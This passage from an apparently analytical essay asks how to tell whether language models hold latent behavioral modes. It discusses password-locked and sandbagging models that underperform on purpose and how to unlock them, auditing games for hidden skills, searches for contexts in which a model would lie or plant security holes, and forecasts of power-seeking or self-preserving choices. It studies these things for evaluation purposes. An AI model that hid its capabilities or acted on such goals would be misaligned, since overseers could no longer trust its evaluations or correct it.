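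A consistent character could still be a role. As Weckauff and colleagues point out, a model can describe itself as misaligned because a malicious assistant would say so, without access to its internal states. In that case, agreement between its actions and its self-description is weaker evidence of a latent mode than it seems.

The best reply to the role-play objection is that a latent mode doesn't have to be sincere. If the weights contain a detailed role that a short input selects, and the model stays in that role on new subjects and while using tools, the role is a mode. The objection is more serious if the model can improvise any character equally well, because then it needn't have stored this one. The invented pattern of conduct would test for that. Because the behavior may be role-play, it also doesn't show that the model pursues hidden goals when nothing in the input calls for the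 role.

Evidence from inside the model helps somewhat. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits appear within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining and can still steer the post-trained model. The weights therefore represent such traits early and keep them, but representing a few traits does not show that the model contains a complete character.

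### One model, many divisions

Another objection is that the same model can be divided into modes in many ways. Wolf and colleagues note that splitting a distribution into two parts that behave differently on average always leaves one part worse than the whole and the other better. This is because the overall score is the weighted average of the two parts' scores. Anyone can therefore find a "bad mode" in any model whose behavior varies.

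The best reply uses several answers from each conversation. Here are three invented models that all give harmful answers 10% of the time:

| Model | One answer harmful | Two out of two | Three out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer has a 10% chance of harm | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20% of conversations have a 50% chance per answer, the rest have none | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10% of conversations have a 70% chance per answer, the rest have 3.3% | 10% | 5% | 3.4% |

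Single answers can't distinguish the three models. Pairs of answers are enough to show that the model in the top row has no separate modes, but distinguishing the other two takes groups of three. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves that 2*m* − 1 observations from the same component are always enough to determine a mixture of *m* components, but 2*m* − 2 sometimes are not. For two modes, this means three answers per conversation.

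The rule requires the answers within a group to be independent once the component is fixed. In a normal conversation they aren't, because each answer becomes part of the input for the next, so one harmful answer may lead to another even if the model has no stored mode. A tester can avoid this by asking each question in a separate copy of the same opening conversation. The results then show whether openings fall into a few distinct types. The tester still has to assume a maximum number of types, and the results describe the model's behavior without showing how the weights produce it.

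### Four cases

The table applies the premises to four results from earlier experiments.

| Case | Reliable? | Not spelled out? | Control model? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced token | Yes, with greedy decoding | Doubtful: the prompt can hold more bits than the token | None | Does not apply |
| Crammed text | Mostly | No: the vector supplies what the model can't predict | None that isolates training | No: the vector disrupts other tasks |
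| Base model as an assistant | Yes, for single questions | Partly: the examples show the style and a refusal | Random weights only | Partly: often weaker on follow-ups |
| Misalignment spread by examples | In few models, and in a minority of answers | Partly: the examples cover one subject | None | Partly: it reaches other subjects but depends on how the prompt presents the examples |

The forced token and the crammed text give almost no evidence about modes. The evidence for a latent mode is strongest for the base model, because it knows far more than its prompt tells it. It also does much better than random weights. With programs of any length, the highest instruction-following score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues got from Olmo3-7B was 26.6% with random weights and 68.5% after pretraining. This supports a latent ability to answer as an assistant more than a latent assistant character.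 For misalignment spread by examples, the biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a control model, since nobody knows whether a model pretrained on text without villains would need more examples.

### When ordinary prompts fail

Developers often want to conclude the opposite, that a model lacks a behavior because no prompt has produced it. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this inference by training models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the coding task, for example, a Deepseek model with 7 billion parameters wrote code like that of a model with 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

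Light fine-tuning often restored most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was usually enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one subject also tended to restore performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. One sample program can't teach a model to code, so the skill must already have been in the weights, as the model's performance with the password confirms.

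Reinforcement learning was less dependable, because it can reward good answers only if the locked model sometimes gives them. It recovered most of the coding skill but did worse in mathematics, where the imitated model was almost never right. The researchers also trained very small transformers that were locked from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data as unlocking those locked later, but the amounts were still small.

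A password-locked model is also the clearest known example of a latent mode, because a short string with no information about the task switches the model from one pattern of behavior to another. But training on two patterns doesn't always separate them. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a lightly trained lock that failed, leaving a model that behaved like an average of its locked and unlocked versions.

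Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their locks against clever prompts, and later work shows that input alone can open some locks. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested two password-locked Mistral models in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. Five examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 57.8% and 51.4%, and supplying the start of the answer worked about as well. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights reached only 28.2% and 17.8%. But when a prompt told Mistral-24B to underperform on a general knowledge test, adding five examples lowered its accuracy from 24.3% to 15.6%. Under the same instruction, adding examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 27.3% to 73.0%.

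Testers face a harder problem when they don't know which models are hiding a skill. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. Another team spent 160 person-hours examining them with prompts, transcripts and activation measurements, and classified only one of the five correctly. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task restored both underperforming models to full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a jump in performance after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was hiding a skill. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals.

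Changing a model's activations can also recover hidden skills with the weights frozen. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion parameters, this had success comparable to fine-tuning. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) extends the approach to four kinds of lock, including ones made by reinforcement learning. As with other steering results, these results don't show that some prompt would bring the skills out.

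### Hidden or never learned

The amount of fine-tuning needed to produce a skill helps indicate whether the skill was hidden or absent. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers removed unwanted material from the pretraining data. These models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge more than ten times as well as models with the best post-training safeguards. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, whereas a single demonstration often unlocked Greenblatt and colleagues' models.

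The measure isn't a pure test of absence, though, because a model can be harder to teach than one that never learned the subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and also trained the model to predict such text badly. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone.

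### Searching for bad contexts

Irving, Bloom and Korbak imagine an AI agent that behaves well in one context but in some sense "knows" of a related context in which it would lie or put a security hole in code. The task is to find that second context. A tester can easily check a candidate by running the model on it and reading the output. Finding the right context probably requires access to the model's activations, and in January 2025 the authors wrote that none of the approaches worked yet.

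A successful search would show that the behavior is reachable. If the context were also short and natural and didn't mention the behavior, that would support the premise that the input did not spell the behavior out. The authors accept that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, may always produce bad outputs even in a model that isn't misbehaving in the relevant sense, and that they are hard to exclude from the definition. In the comments, one author suggests asking whether the AI would behave badly "of its own accord" on inputs not designed to attack it.

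A failed search would establish much less, because it may have missed a context that works. Irving, Bloom and Korbak also acknowledge that constructing a whole bad context might be harder for a model than determining that one exists, though they doubt this is most of the problem.

### Forecasting behavior that has not appeared

A developer who can't show that a behavior is absent may still be able to estimate how often it will occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by measuring a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behavior. This gives information even when every answer in the test was harmless. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, they find that for large *n*

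−log Q(n) ≈ c · n^(−k)

where *c* and *k* are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from −6 to −4, so each further factor of ten in *n* should shrink it by another third. One query in 10,000 would then exceed 0.2%, and one in 100,000 would exceed 1.7%.

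Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the predicted probability for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They also forecast how often different system prompts would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of five percentage points for the riskiest prompt.

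Such a forecast can warn of a behavior that no test has shown, and a low figure can reassure a developer about ordinary use. It can't show that a behavior is absent, because the formula always gives a probability above zero. It also doesn't show whether the rare answers belong to one mode or have unrelated causes. The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that nobody adapts their attacks to the model. Searching for the worst inputs covers some of the cases these assumptions exclude, but Jones and colleagues caution that a search can find behavior too rare ever to occur in use, or miss a real danger by trying the wrong kind of input.
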